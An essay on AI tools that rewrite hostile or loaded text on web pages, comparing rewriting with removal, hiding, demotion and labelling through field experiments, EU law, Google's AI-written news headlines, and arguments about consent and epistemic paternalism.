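People act on what they read, and restoring the original text doesn't undo those actions. Suppose a tool rewrites a post saying that "only a fool would trust the reckless council" to read "The council reduced library funding by 4%", and a reader replies "I agree completely." Everyone without the tool sees the reader agreeing with the original post. If the reader restores the original an hour later, they can delete the reply, but other people may already have read it.

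Forum software already creates a milder version of this problem. Discourse (2026) describes a support post whose writer explained, in German, that their English wasn't very good. English readers see the whole post, including that sentence, in natural English, with only a small icon next to the date to mark it as translated. Readers can still tell from the sentence itself that the post was translated, but a comment that a model has softened usually contains no such clue.

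Altered text can also be published. BBC's *Snake joke slithers into New York Times story* reports that in 2018 *The New York Times* published an online article that called the Great Recession "the time of shedding and cold rocks", because an editor had installed a browser extension that adds snake jokes to web pages. *Wired* had made a similar mistake in 2016, when an article referred to Donald Trump as "someone with tiny hands" and its production team assumed the joke was deliberate. Professional editors who missed changes this odd would probably also miss a sensible paraphrase.

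In a more recent case, *The New York Times* quoted the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre on 14 April 2026 as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" (Pixel Envy, *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*). According to the newspaper's correction, reproduced in Willison (2026), an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The correction came on 1 May, after readers of the printed edition had already seen the quotation. The reporter had used a research tool, not a rewriting extension, but someone who copies a rewritten sentence could make the same error.

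Restoring the original text doesn't change screenshots taken while the rewrite was showing. If someone shares a screenshot of a rewritten comment, viewers see the model's words under the author's name, and an author who denies writing them may look dishonest. On pages that redraw themselves, the safest place for a label marking the rewrite is a side panel, but a screenshot of the comment alone won't include it.

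The most serious mistake would be to soften a threat. Suppose a journalist receives this message: "You'll regret that article. I know which train you take." A model might turn it into "I disagree with your article, and I've seen you on the train." Reading that version, the journalist might not keep a copy, tell anyone or change trains. Restoring the original a week later would reveal the threat, but the journalist would already have gone a week without taking precautions. A developer can reduce this risk by having the tool leave possible threats unchanged, but the tool would have to recognise them reliably.

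### Marks, logs and showing the original first

Developers can address some of these problems, but the measures have mostly been tested on other kinds of content, if at all.

The simplest remedy is a visible mark on every edit. Vigil has one, but Kang and colleagues didn't test whether readers notice it or whether it changes what they think of the author. A mark on the text itself would at least appear in screenshots. It could also include the kind of change the model made, such as "insult removed", so readers can judge whether the original is worth seeing. Research on blurred images suggests that such a description would satisfy some readers' curiosity, so it might inform them without making them restore the original more often.

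A log of changes that lists each original beside its rewrite would help someone who needed to check a quotation or a reply after leaving the page. Nobody appears to have tested such a log, but experiments on corrections suggest that showing both versions is useful. *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*, by Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim, reports two experiments in which reminding people of a false headline when correcting it improved both their memory and the accuracy of their beliefs. The log should also remain available for some time. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* describes earlier research in which people drifted back towards believing myths more after longer delays, when they remembered the corrections less well.

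An explicit note when the text changes back might help too. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reports that people took longer to read passages that retracted earlier information, probably because they were working to absorb the correction. A tool that swaps one sentence for another without a note doesn't show readers that anything has been retracted.

Showing the original first avoids a misleading first impression, and it is the measure best tested on live websites. DeArrow offers it as an option, according to its developer's reply in *Reviews for DeArrow*. In Kovacs and DeNero's test, however, so few visitors clicked through to the translation that the larger site lost most of the extra scrolling and clicking that translation had brought. If on-page rewriting worked the same way, most people would never see the calmer text.

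Prompts are a possible compromise. In a second experiment by Ofcom, 4% of people checked their content settings without a prompt, compared with 17% to 23% with one. Prompts that stressed how easy it was to change the settings worked better than prompts about taking control. A rewriting tool could offer the original, one click away, when a reader starts to reply to a rewritten post or copy from it. This would interrupt readers much less often than a prompt on every post, and they would see it before acting on words the author didn't write.

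## How does rewriting differ from removing, hiding or labelling content?

Rewriting is the only common way of dealing with hostile or manipulative text that changes what the author appears to have said. The others change whether people see a post, how easily they find it, or what appears beside it.

Content removal takes a post down, so readers can no longer find it in that place. Hiding puts a post behind a blur, a warning or a collapsed thread that readers can click to open. Demotion moves a post lower in a feed, where fewer people will see it. Labelling leaves the post in view and adds a note, such as a fact-checker's rating. Rewriting leaves the post in its place but replaces the author's words with a model's.

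| | Removal | Hiding behind a click | Demotion | Labelling | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What readers lose | The whole post | Nothing, if they click | Nothing, if they scroll far enough | Nothing | Tone, and sometimes facts, quotations or qualifiers |
| Can they tell? | Only if a notice or a broken thread remains | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Only if the tool marks the change |
| Whose view changes | Usually everyone's | Everyone's, or that of readers who chose the setting | Everyone who uses that feed | Usually everyone's | One reader's with a reader-side tool, everyone's with platform-side rewriting |
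| The author's words | Gone from that place | Intact but covered | Intact but harder to find | Intact, with someone else's comment attached | Replaced, under the author's name |
| Undoing it | The platform can put the post back, perhaps after interest has faded | One click | The platform can raise the post again, perhaps too late | The platform can take the label off | Exact if the tool saved the original, though an impression may remain |
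| What a mistake costs | Readers miss a legitimate post | An unneeded click, or a post that people skip | A good post loses readers, and its author may never know why | Unfair doubt about a sound post | Readers believe the author wrote something they didn't |

### When each one goes wrong

A wrong removal leaves readers without information they should have had, while a wrong rewrite can give them false information. Suppose a tool acts on the blogger's sentence about the library cut. If it removes the sentence, readers don't know what the blogger thinks, but they may find out from someone else. If it changes the sentence to say that the council cut funding "to balance its budget", readers wrongly believe that this is the blogger's view. They have no reason to check, because the sentence reads well and has the blogger's name on it.

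Readers don't always notice removed content either. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that removed toxic posts from people's feeds. The posts below moved up to fill the space, though the extension replaced toxic Facebook comments with the words "Deleted comment". People whose feeds were filtered were no more likely than others to report a change in their experience of social media. So a removed post can be as hard to notice as a rewritten one, but removing a post doesn't misquote its author.

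When a tool flags a harmless post by mistake, rewriting the post loses less than removing it, but rewriting can also attribute invented claims to the author, which removal can't. Suppose a tool flags 100 posts, 40 of them harmless, and one rewrite in 20 contains an invented claim. If the tool removes all 100, readers lose 40 harmless posts. If it rewrites them, readers keep most of what those 40 people wrote, but about five of the 100 authors appear to have said something they didn't. Which is better depends on how often the detector and the rewriting model make mistakes, and on how much worse a false statement is than a missing one.

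### Is rewriting censorship?

People who build rewriting tools often present them as an alternative to censorship. Censorship, in the ordinary sense, means that someone with power over a channel stops willing readers from getting what a writer wanted to tell them. Whether rewriting counts as censorship depends mostly on who chose it and whether readers can still get the original.

Kang and colleagues list "no censorship" among the principles behind Vigil, because it never blocks or removes content unilaterally and one click reverses anything it does. This is a good defence of a reader-side tool, because the reader chose it and everyone else still sees what the author wrote. People don't call it censorship when someone skips a post, mutes an account or asks a friend for the gist of an article.

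Vigil's automatic mode weakens the defence slightly, because the reader decides once about posts that nobody has written yet. But the reader still makes that decision and can reverse it.

The defence is much weaker when the platform does the rewriting. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* also presents rewriting as an alternative to censoring speech, but in its design users are "presented only with the moderated version". They can't see the original, just as if the platform had removed it. If a platform softened the blogger's sentence for everyone, the charge that the council is reckless would disappear from the discussion, and the council would seem to have a milder critic than it does. The blogger might prefer removal, which at least wouldn't make them appear to have said something else.

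Removing a gratuitous insult suppresses only the tone of a text, but removing a judgement such as "reckless" also suppresses a criticism. A platform that drops such words is deciding which criticisms the public gets to read.

A platform could also offer a button to restore the original text, which would make rewriting more like hiding content behind a click. But few people would probably press it, as in the website translation test. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes a filter on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, that hid offensive comments by default. Readers could switch to "All Comments", but did so in under 1% of the cases where the option appeared.

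It is debatable whether an original that hardly anyone opens is really available. A library hasn't banned a book just because nobody borrows it, but a platform that sets the default for millions of people can nearly eliminate a phrase from public debate without deleting it anywhere. If a working button restores the original, rewriting doesn't seem to be censorship, because anyone who wants the author's words can have them. It can still misrepresent the author, since most readers will take the model's words for the author's unless the change is clearly marked.

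### Would a platform have to explain an altered post?

EU law requires platforms to explain removals, but it is less clear about rewrites. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (2022), a service that hosts users' content must give an author a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts the visibility of a post it considers illegal or against its terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, and how the author can challenge the decision.

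The article mentions removing content, disabling access to it and demoting it, but not altering it. An author could argue that these are only examples, and that replacing the original wording disables access to it. The platform could reply that the post is still visible to the same audience. The author's argument seems stronger if readers can't restore the original. No court appears to have settled the question. The European Commission's public database of these statements has a category for labelled content, even though labelling leaves the wording intact, but none for altered content, which a platform would have to report as "other".

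The law may also have a gap. The duty to explain depends on the platform's grounds for acting, so it might not apply if a platform softened lawful posts that broke no rules, only to make its feed calmer. An author could then get an explanation for a demoted post but not for a rewritten one. A platform that rewrote posts because they broke its rule against insults would find it harder to avoid the duty.

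Article 17 wouldn't normally cover a tool like Vigil, because the extension's developer doesn't host the posts and the reader's choice doesn't restrict what anyone else sees.

### What happens when software hides hostile posts

Several large field experiments have tested what happens when hostile posts disappear. The researchers usually call this hiding or filtering, but participants in the browser experiments could not bring a post back by clicking, so for them it worked like removal.

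For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install an extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group. It hid only 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared, but the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%.

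People in that group spent 9% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and 1.8 minutes more on other sites, mainly other social media. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The researchers conclude that platforms face a trade-off, because hiding toxic posts reduces the attention and advertising they get. Rewriting keeps the posts, so it might avoid some of that loss. But it might not, because their survey experiment suggests that toxicity itself makes people curious enough to open the comments.

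Grüning and Katsaros report different results from two trials on Nextdoor, with 100,000 users each. In the first, the filter hid a comment only after somebody had reported it, by which time many people had read it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The researchers found no significant effect in either trial on how often people visited, how much they read or what they wrote, including how often they posted offensive content.

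The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The browser extension hid anything with a toxicity score above 0.3, while the second Nextdoor trial used a different classifier and a cut-off of 0.70, so it probably hid fewer posts, and harsher ones. Nextdoor users also post under their real names, to people who live nearby.

Grüning and Katsaros also discuss an earlier study of Facebook comments, in which removal made commenters less likely to post similar comments later but filtering had no significant effect. Facebook told commenters when it removed a comment but not when it filtered one. A silent rewrite would probably work like filtering, because the commenter wouldn't learn that anyone had objected. It might even encourage similar comments if readers responded warmly to the softened version.

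People may also seek out content that software removes. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in which changes to a feed led users to view 27% fewer toxic posts. The number they shared fell by less, because they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw.

The most surprising result is from the mental health experiment, which followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, participants who had toxic posts hidden had worse symptoms of anxiety and depression than the control group, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding harmless posts at random had no such effect, so the change seems to have come from removing toxicity rather than from removing posts in general. However, fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled completed enough of the study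 for the main analysis. The dropouts were spread evenly between the groups, which makes bias less likely, but the remaining participants may not be typical.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the main reason is social. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and symptoms worsened more for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users. When the extension hid an angry post by a friend, it also hid what that friend was angry about. A rewrite could keep that information, which is probably the best argument for rewriting over hiding. But participants also came to rate their own moral qualities lower relative to other people's, perhaps because they saw fewer rude people to compare themselves with. If so, softening the posts could have the same effect as hiding them. The experiment had no group that saw rewrites, so it can't show whether rewriting would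 have helped.

### Demotion and labels

Demotion and labelling avoid the risk of misquotation because they leave the author's words alone.

In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025), a model looks at two items at a time and decides which, if either, is harmful. An item gains a point each time the model picks it, and the software then puts the items with the most points last in the feed. A feed of 20 items has 190 possible pairs, so this takes far more work than scoring each item once.

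The researchers tested the method on simulated feeds made from YouTube videos, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. When half of the items were harmful, the share of harmless items among the first five rose from 74.8% to 86.1%. When 10% were harmful, it rose from 70.5% to 90.5%.

The starting figures are hard to explain. The researchers drew the items at random, so the first five should have been about 50% harmless in the feeds with the most harm and 90% in those with the least. Measured from those figures, the improvement was much larger than reported in the most harmful feeds and close to zero in the least harmful. The test also involved no readers.

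Oak and colleagues argue that demotion preserves transparency, diverse viewpoints and freedom of expression better than deletion does. Demotion does keep every post available, but the claim about transparency is doubtful because, as Grüning and Katsaros point out, platforms typically demote posts without telling the author or the readers. A reader who sees a label or a marked rewrite knows more about what the software has done.

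*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes an extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, and reports less polarization without a loss of engagement. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, which suggests that many people who try a reader-side tool won't keep using it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that moving hostile partisan posts within X feeds changed how people felt about the opposing party. Software may therefore be able to reduce some of the harm of hostile posts without rewriting them.

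There is strong evidence that warning labels work, but most of it is about false news. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. They also worked on people with the least trust in fact-checkers, though less strongly.

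In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warning labels on some false headlines made people rate the unlabelled false headlines as slightly more accurate. Marking rewritten sentences could similarly make readers think that the software had checked and approved everything else on the page.

A label also doesn't help readers who want to avoid abuse, because the abuse is still visible. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest covering each toxic post and labelling the cover, so that readers know what kind of post it is and can decide whether to open it. If a post were covered by mistake, readers could still open it with a click, and its author would not be misquoted.

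### Blocking or rewriting a chatbot's answers

The closest published comparison of blocking and rewriting concerns chatbots. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, July 2026) tested both on 1,250 conversations that deliberately included many harmful requests. A filter checked each answer before the user saw it. In one version, the system blocked any answer the filter flagged. In the other, a small model rewrote the flagged answer, and the filter checked the rewritten version.

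| Outcome | Blocking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| User gets a safe, relevant answer | 85.68% | 95.04% |
| User gets no answer | 9.60% | 0.24% |
| User sees a harmful answer | 2.40% | 2.40% |

Rewriting recovered nearly all the blocked answers, and human reviewers judged that all 117 rewrites users would have seen were safe and relevant. The same 30 harmful answers got through with both blocking and rewriting, because neither method can act on text that the filter doesn't flag.

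Some rewrites that count as successes lose useful content. Hu and colleagues examined 109 rewrites and found that 72 were refusals with some explanation or a safer suggestion. These averaged 61 words, compared with 326 in the original answers. In some conversations related to self-harm, the rewrite left out a hotline or other crisis resources that the original answer had included. The researchers couldn't estimate how often this happened. Such a rewrite can pass a safety filter and still be worse than the original for someone in crisis.

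We can't conclude much from these results about whether rewriting is better than removal on a web page. A chatbot's answer has no human author to misquote, the company that runs the chatbot can replace its output freely, and the user wants a useful answer rather than a faithful record of the first draft. In a second test, on public data, even the rewrites that weren't disguised refusals had an average cosine similarity of only 0.52 to the original answers. That may be fine for a chatbot, but a similar score for a blogger's post would be a reason to suspect that much of its content had been lost. Blocking is also worse for the user in a chat, where they get nothing, than in a feed, where the next post moves up.

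The loss of crisis information is still a useful warning for browser tools. A commenter in a distressing thread might post a hotline number, and a model that tones down the comment could drop the number. Ordinary code can check that a rewrite keeps phone numbers, links and quotations, but it can't easily check that the rewrite keeps the meaning of a sentence such as "please call someone tonight".

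### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared rewriting with removal for people reading posts by other people. Two studies come fairly close.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 80 people to moderate 100 comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. One group read the originals, and another read versions in which a model had softened the offensive expressions. The second group rated the hateful comments as slightly less severe, at 3.66 on average compared with 3.94. Three-quarters of them felt the softening had protected them, but their mood and fatigue after the task were no better than the first group's.

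One possible reason is that they spent longer on the comments, averaging 26 minutes instead of 18, partly because they were trying to guess the original wording. Ordinary readers don't have to decide whether to delete anything, so they might guess less. The softening didn't reduce accuracy overall, but in interviews some participants who had been unable to see the original slurs wanted to delete comments they had kept.

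*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2025) presents DIY-MOD, an extension for people who can be distressed by ordinary posts, such as someone with a phobia or someone who has had a miscarriage. The user describes what to avoid, and the extension blurs, covers or rewrites the matching parts of Reddit posts. Fifteen people tried it for about an hour, and twelve of them later compared pairs of altered posts. Participants generally felt more in control, and considered the marks on altered posts essential.

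When a whole post in the study was about the sensitive subject, a rewrite couldn't avoid the subject and keep the meaning, so the extension often covered the post with a warning instead. Participants tended to keep the context when the information mattered to them, and preferred a complete cover when the content was too distressing. Blurred words made one participant want to know more, while another liked a cover that explained why it was there. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh didn't test a version in which the post was missing.

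A proper test would randomly assign people to see hostile posts in their original form, with a label, behind a cover, rewritten, or not at all. It would measure their mood, what they learned, and what they believed each author had said. It should also include a group that sees randomly chosen harmless posts rewritten, to separate the effect of softening hostility from the effect of reading a model's prose. Until someone runs such a test, the case for rewriting over removal depends on combining results from experiments that each tested only part of the question.

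### When removal is the better tool

Rewriting is the wrong tool when a post's harm comes from its information rather than its tone, because a faithful rewrite keeps the information. For example, a model could turn "That lying rat of a councillor lives at 14 Mill Lane, go and tell him what you think" into "The councillor lives at 14 Mill Lane, and residents may wish to share their views with him." This removes the insult but keeps the address and the invitation, and makes the post look respectable.

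Harmful instructions raise the same problem. Changing the tone of a post about making a poison leaves the instructions usable, and a model that tidies up a rambling post may make them easier to follow. A rewrite could leave out the dangerous steps, but it would then no longer be faithful to the original. The platform would in effect have removed the content and left a misleading post under the author's name.

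Rewriting doesn't work for threats, because a faithful version is still a threat and a softened one may stop the target from taking precautions. A platform can remove the threat from public view, but it should keep a copy because the target and the police need the exact words.

A reader-side tool can't solve these problems, whatever it does to the text, because it changes only what its own user sees. The councillor is in danger from other people who read the address, and they would still see it. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh accept this limit and assume that platforms must remove clearly illegal content, such as credible incitement to violence.

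A platform can remove only part of a post. If a long and useful complaint about a councillor includes his address, the platform can replace the address with "[address removed]" and leave the rest unchanged. Readers can see that an address was removed, and every remaining word is the author's own.

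## May software change what people read without asking them?

Few people object when readers turn on a tool that rewrites pages only for themselves. The question is harder when a company, a parent or an employer makes that choice, especially if the reader never learns that anything changed. In the best-documented case, Google has been putting AI-written headlines on other people's news stories.

### Google's headlines

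Google Discover is a feed of news stories on Android phones and in the Google app. In late 2025 Google began testing AI-written headlines there. 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* reports that the AI gave one of the site's own articles the headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which is false. The article advised readers not to buy a faster wireless charger because it wouldn't make much difference. Android Authority reports that, in the same test, "Steam Machine price revealed" appeared above a story that revealed no price.

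In January 2026 Google told The Verge that its AI headlines in Discover were now a standing feature. Hollister (2026), in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, reports that Discover used the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" for a PCMag article that said the opposite. The Commerce Department had dropped its proposed restrictions only because another agency had already made them redundant, and the article warned readers about misleading headlines on this point. Jim Fisher, who wrote the article, told Hollister that Google should use the headline a person wrote, or the summary that publications already supply to search engines.

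Google denies that these are rewritten headlines. A spokesperson told Hollister that each one introduces an AI overview of a "trending topic", draws on several sites, and "performs well for user satisfaction". Hollister objects that each topic looks like a single publication's story, with that publication's picture and a link to its article. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) adds that many topics link to only one story. Google discloses that AI generated the text, but 9to5Google found the notice under the "See more" button. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) raises the concern that readers will blame publishers for Google's mistakes.

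User satisfaction is weak evidence that readers approve of rewritten headlines. Someone who read that the drone ban was over, believed it and scrolled on may have been satisfied. The figure would be stronger evidence if it came from people who knew that Google had written the headlines and how often those headlines were wrong.

Publishers' own headlines can be misleading. Hollister found that Discover had left "Star Wars Outlaws Free Download Available For Less Than 24 Hours" unchanged, although the article revealed that there was only one free copy and that only UK residents could enter to win it. A more accurate headline would have helped readers, so the case against Google's rewriting can't be that publishers always know best. But Google can also reduce clickbait without changing anyone's words. Two weeks after Hollister's article, Google (2026) announced an update to Discover that would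 show less of it.

Google has also tested rewritten headlines in its main search results, as The Verge reported in March 2026. One Verge writer tried a "cheat on everything" AI tool and said in the headline that it didn't help. According to Gadget Review's *Google’s Search Engine Is Now Rewriting Headlines With AI*, Google's version was "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which omits the verdict and reads almost like an advert. Google didn't tell readers that AI had changed the headline. 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI* reports that the test also covered websites outside news.

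Shelby Blackley, who manages search for the newsroom of The Athletic, told CJR that it felt "almost like all control is being taken away". Google answered that it had used automated systems to produce titles in search results for many years, and that the test was meant to match titles better to people's searches. TechRepublic's *Google’s AI Is Rewriting Headlines* quotes the company calling it "a small and narrow experiment". By April Google had told CJR that it had no plans to launch the feature, though it would run similar tests. Google doesn't appear to have launched the feature since.

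Discover, however, has kept moving towards AI-written text. Southern (2026), in *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*, describes job listings from October for teams that would generate and recommend such content. Southern's *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (2026) describes an internal plan for a feed that could cover events nobody has published anything about. That text couldn't misrepresent a publisher's article, but readers would have no original to go back to. Southern also reported that some people couldn't click through from Discover's AI summaries to the sources. Google attributed this to a bug in an experiment that it has since turned off.

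Google holds other websites to a stricter standard. According to Southern's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (2026), Google now asks them in its guidance to check AI-generated content, including titles, by hand before publishing it, and the drone headline would have failed that check.

### Four degrees of consent

There are several ways to ask a reader's permission, and some systems don't ask at all.

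| Degree of consent | What the reader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A click for each edit | Sees the original and requests a rewrite | Vigil's ordinary mode |
| A standing setting | Decides once to have a certain kind of text rewritten | Vigil's automatic mode, DeArrow |
| A default with notice | Nothing, but can see that the text has changed and can undo it | Discourse's translated posts, which carry a small icon |
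| A silent change | Nothing, and doesn't know about it | Google's test of headlines in Search |

Discover's AI headlines fall somewhere between a default with notice and a silent change. Readers see the notice only if they tap "See more", and most people skim their feeds.

The Blind mode of Social-Annotate, the research extension described earlier, is also hard to classify. Participants don't know which posts the researchers have altered, but they can agree beforehand to take part in a study, and the researchers can explain everything afterwards. People who saw the altered headlines in Google Search hadn't volunteered in that way.

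Vigil's automatic mode is hard to reconcile with the safeguard its developers describe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can flag harmless text, but say that "all interventions require user action". In automatic mode, though, the reader chooses only once whether to rewrite or hide flagged text by default, and the paper presents it as a benefit that the reader never sees the manipulative text first.

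The statement is true in the sense that the user switches on automatic mode. But automatic mode skips the safeguard, which was the reader's check on each flagged phrase. The statement should apply only to the ordinary mode, and automatic mode needs a different safeguard, such as a list of recent changes for the reader to review.

A reader who turns on a standing setting may also not have agreed to every change it makes. Someone who asks for calmer wording has accepted the loss of some insults, but probably not the removal of qualifiers such as "perhaps" or a shift in the author's opinion towards the model's biases. They also didn't choose the new model that the developer switches to six months later. A developer could deal with much of this by stating which parts of a text the tool will preserve and asking for consent again if that changes.

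For someone who wants to avoid abuse, a standing setting is probably a better form of consent than having to request each rewrite, because they would have to read the abuse before making the request. People also tend to click through frequent prompts without reading them, as they do with cookie banners in Europe. A setting that is on by default is much weaker evidence of what people want, because most people leave defaults alone.

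### When someone else switches it on

Sometimes one person chooses the tool and another reads the result. For example, a student made the browser extension *Detoxifyr* for a science fair and offers it for "your child/yourself". Its Chrome Web Store page listed ten users. One model checks the text of each page for toxicity and another rewrites whatever the first one flags. If the rewrite fails, the extension blocks the text instead. The student says that rewriting spares users the "perception of censorship" that comes with other parental controls.

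It does spare them that perception. The student also says that users mostly don't realise anything has changed. Children who don't know a page has been rewritten can't argue about the limit their parents have set, as they could if the page were blocked. But Detoxifyr has a "show original" button that children are free to use, so a child who knows about it has more freedom than most parental controls allow.

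Parents often skip frightening pages in a bedtime story or change the ending, and few people call this manipulation. There is little point in asking a small child for consent, since the child couldn't understand the question. A fifteen-year-old could understand it, and also has more need of the original text. If the tool turns a classmate's cruel message into a mild one, the teenager may go to school the next day unaware that there is a problem. The case for telling the child about the changes therefore gets stronger with age, and by the teens it is hard to see a good reason for secrecy.

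ProxyLLM, the extension that softens messages to customer service staff, raises the issue of consent in the workplace. Jo and Seo designed it to run automatically. The worker can still switch to the original text, so it looks like a standing setting, but whether it is one depends on the employer. If a manager fixes the setting, or judges staff by how cheerfully they reply, the worker isn't really free to switch.

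An employer has good reasons to protect staff from abuse, and most staff would probably accept an offer to have customers' angry messages softened. The objection is to the employer deciding for them, because some will want to know how angry a customer is. The simplest solution is to let each worker choose, and to mark the softened messages.

Customers who write to complain also want the company to know how upset they are, and nobody asked them whether a model could take that out. But companies have always decided how they read their post, and a clerk who summarises a furious letter as "customer wants refund" does the customer no wrong. The customer can fairly object only if the softening changes the outcome, as when an urgent case goes to the back of the queue because it no longer sounds urgent.

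### Epistemic paternalism

The argument for rewriting text without readers' consent is that it might leave them with more accurate beliefs. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" for controlling what information people get in order to improve their judgement. In the standard example, a judge may keep the jury from hearing about a defendant's earlier crimes, even if they are relevant, because jurors would probably give them too much weight. Goldman thought such control could sometimes be justified. Loaded language might be a similar case, since readers also tend to give it too much weight.

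Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij developed the idea in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). On his account, an epistemic paternalist interferes with another person's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they end up believing or knowing. Vigil isn't paternalist in this sense because readers choose to install it, but a platform that softened everyone's feed for their own good without asking them would be.

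Ahlstrom-Vij also argues that the platform shouldn't just offer the tool to those who want it, because people tend to be overconfident about their own judgement. The readers whom loaded language sways most may be the surest that it doesn't affect them, and they won't install anything. If that is right, a voluntary tool will mostly reach people who need it less, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that reader-side tools will improve public debate.

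However, Ahlstrom-Vij allows interference only if the available evidence makes it highly likely that the people affected will be better off in what they know, and only if the interference doesn't conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones. On-page rewriting falls far short of the first requirement. Feroz and Kunst found that headlines with milder words had no detectable effect on readers' trust, and in the tests of neutral rewriting described earlier, models dropped quotations and qualifiers and sometimes invented things. For a reader who wouldn't have been swayed by the loaded language anyway, a rewrite offers no improvement and may remove information.

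The comparison with a trial is also weaker than it looks. Jurors know that rules of evidence exist. The lawyers on both sides know what the judge has excluded and can object, and a higher court can review the decision. Readers of a silently rewritten page have none of these protections. A judge who excludes a statement also normally keeps it from the jury, which is closer to removing text than to rewriting it. Rewriting is more like a judge secretly rewording a witness's testimony and reading it out as the witness's own, which would be unacceptable.

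If a future model almost never lost a fact, a platform would have a much better case that rewriting helps people judge the facts. But people also read to find out what others think and how strongly, and rewriting would still leave those readers worse off.

A more modest argument for letting platforms change text without asking is that they already decide what everyone sees. A feed has to put something first, nobody consents to each ranking decision, and a company that runs thousands of experiments can't ask about every one. This is a good argument against requiring a click for each change, but it doesn't justify keeping the change secret, because a label takes no effort from the reader. Rewriting also differs from ranking because it can make an author appear to say something they didn't.

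### Is it manipulation to remove manipulation in secret?

Suppose a platform silently changes "gutted" to "reduced" so that readers will judge a council's budget more calmly. This looks like manipulation, even if the intention is good, because the working definition used earlier is influence by means other than reasons and evidence.

The best reply is that removing an improper influence isn't the same as adding one. If a shop plays slow music to keep customers browsing and someone turns it off, the customers may behave differently without anyone having argued with them. But it would be odd to say that the person who turned it off had manipulated them. A rewrite might similarly leave readers freer to think for themselves.

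That reply works better for deletion than for rewriting. Turning off the music leaves silence, but a model that takes out "gutted" has to replace it with another word. "Reduced", "trimmed" and "cut" each suggest something slightly different, and in the experiments on euphemisms described earlier, softer words also shifted people's judgements. So the platform has replaced the writer's influence with its own. That influence may be smaller or fairer, but readers can't judge that unless they know the wording was changed.

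The answer depends largely on which account of manipulation is right. If manipulation is a kind of trickery, a silent rewrite is manipulative because it gives readers a false belief about who chose the words, and visibly marking the change would largely solve the problem. If manipulation is a kind of pressure, even a silent rewrite may not be manipulative, since it doesn't pressure anyone. If manipulation means bypassing reason, marking the change helps but may not be enough, because calmer words could still affect a reader who knows that a model wrote them.

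One way to judge a rewriting tool is to ask whether it would still work if readers knew about it. A rewrite that spares someone an insult works just as well when labelled. If a platform's rewrites have the desired effect only when nobody notices them, that is a reason to be suspicious of the effect. Research is an exception because knowing about a change can spoil an experiment, so participants should agree in advance and get an explanation afterwards.

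### What authors can reasonably demand

Hollister compares Google to a bookshop that replaces the covers of the books on display. The comparison combines two complaints, that publishers should be able to market their own work and that nobody should attribute words to them that they didn't write.

The complaint about marketing is weaker than the complaint about misquotation. Search engines have always decided how to present their links, and it is hard to see why publishers should control that. The complaint about misquotation applies just as much to an unpaid blogger, and misquotation harms readers as well as authors. If "US reverses foreign drone ban" brought PCMag extra clicks, it did not hurt PCMag's marketing, but readers who didn't click were left with a false belief and may have thought PCMag was the source.

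The usual answer is that people may view a page however they like. They enlarge the type, block adverts, and strip out the layout to make an article easier to read. In *German court decision*, eyeo, the company behind the ad blocker Adblock Plus, calls this freedom "digital self-determination". A comment under an article on the legal blog IPKat argues that if changing how a page looks infringed copyright, the makers of browsers, operating systems and screens would all be infringing it too.

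This is convincing about appearance, but larger type doesn't change what an author seems to claim. A defender of rewriting could make a better comparison with translation, which changes every word with hardly any author objecting. But readers of a translation generally know that it is one, and a good translator tries to keep the writer's anger, while a rewriting tool removes it on purpose. If the reader knows that, the author has little to complain about, because the reader isn't treating the new words as the author's.

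Knowing about the tool may not be enough. Someone who switched it on in March may have forgotten by June, or may not realise that a particular sentence has changed, so the mark needs to be on the sentence itself.

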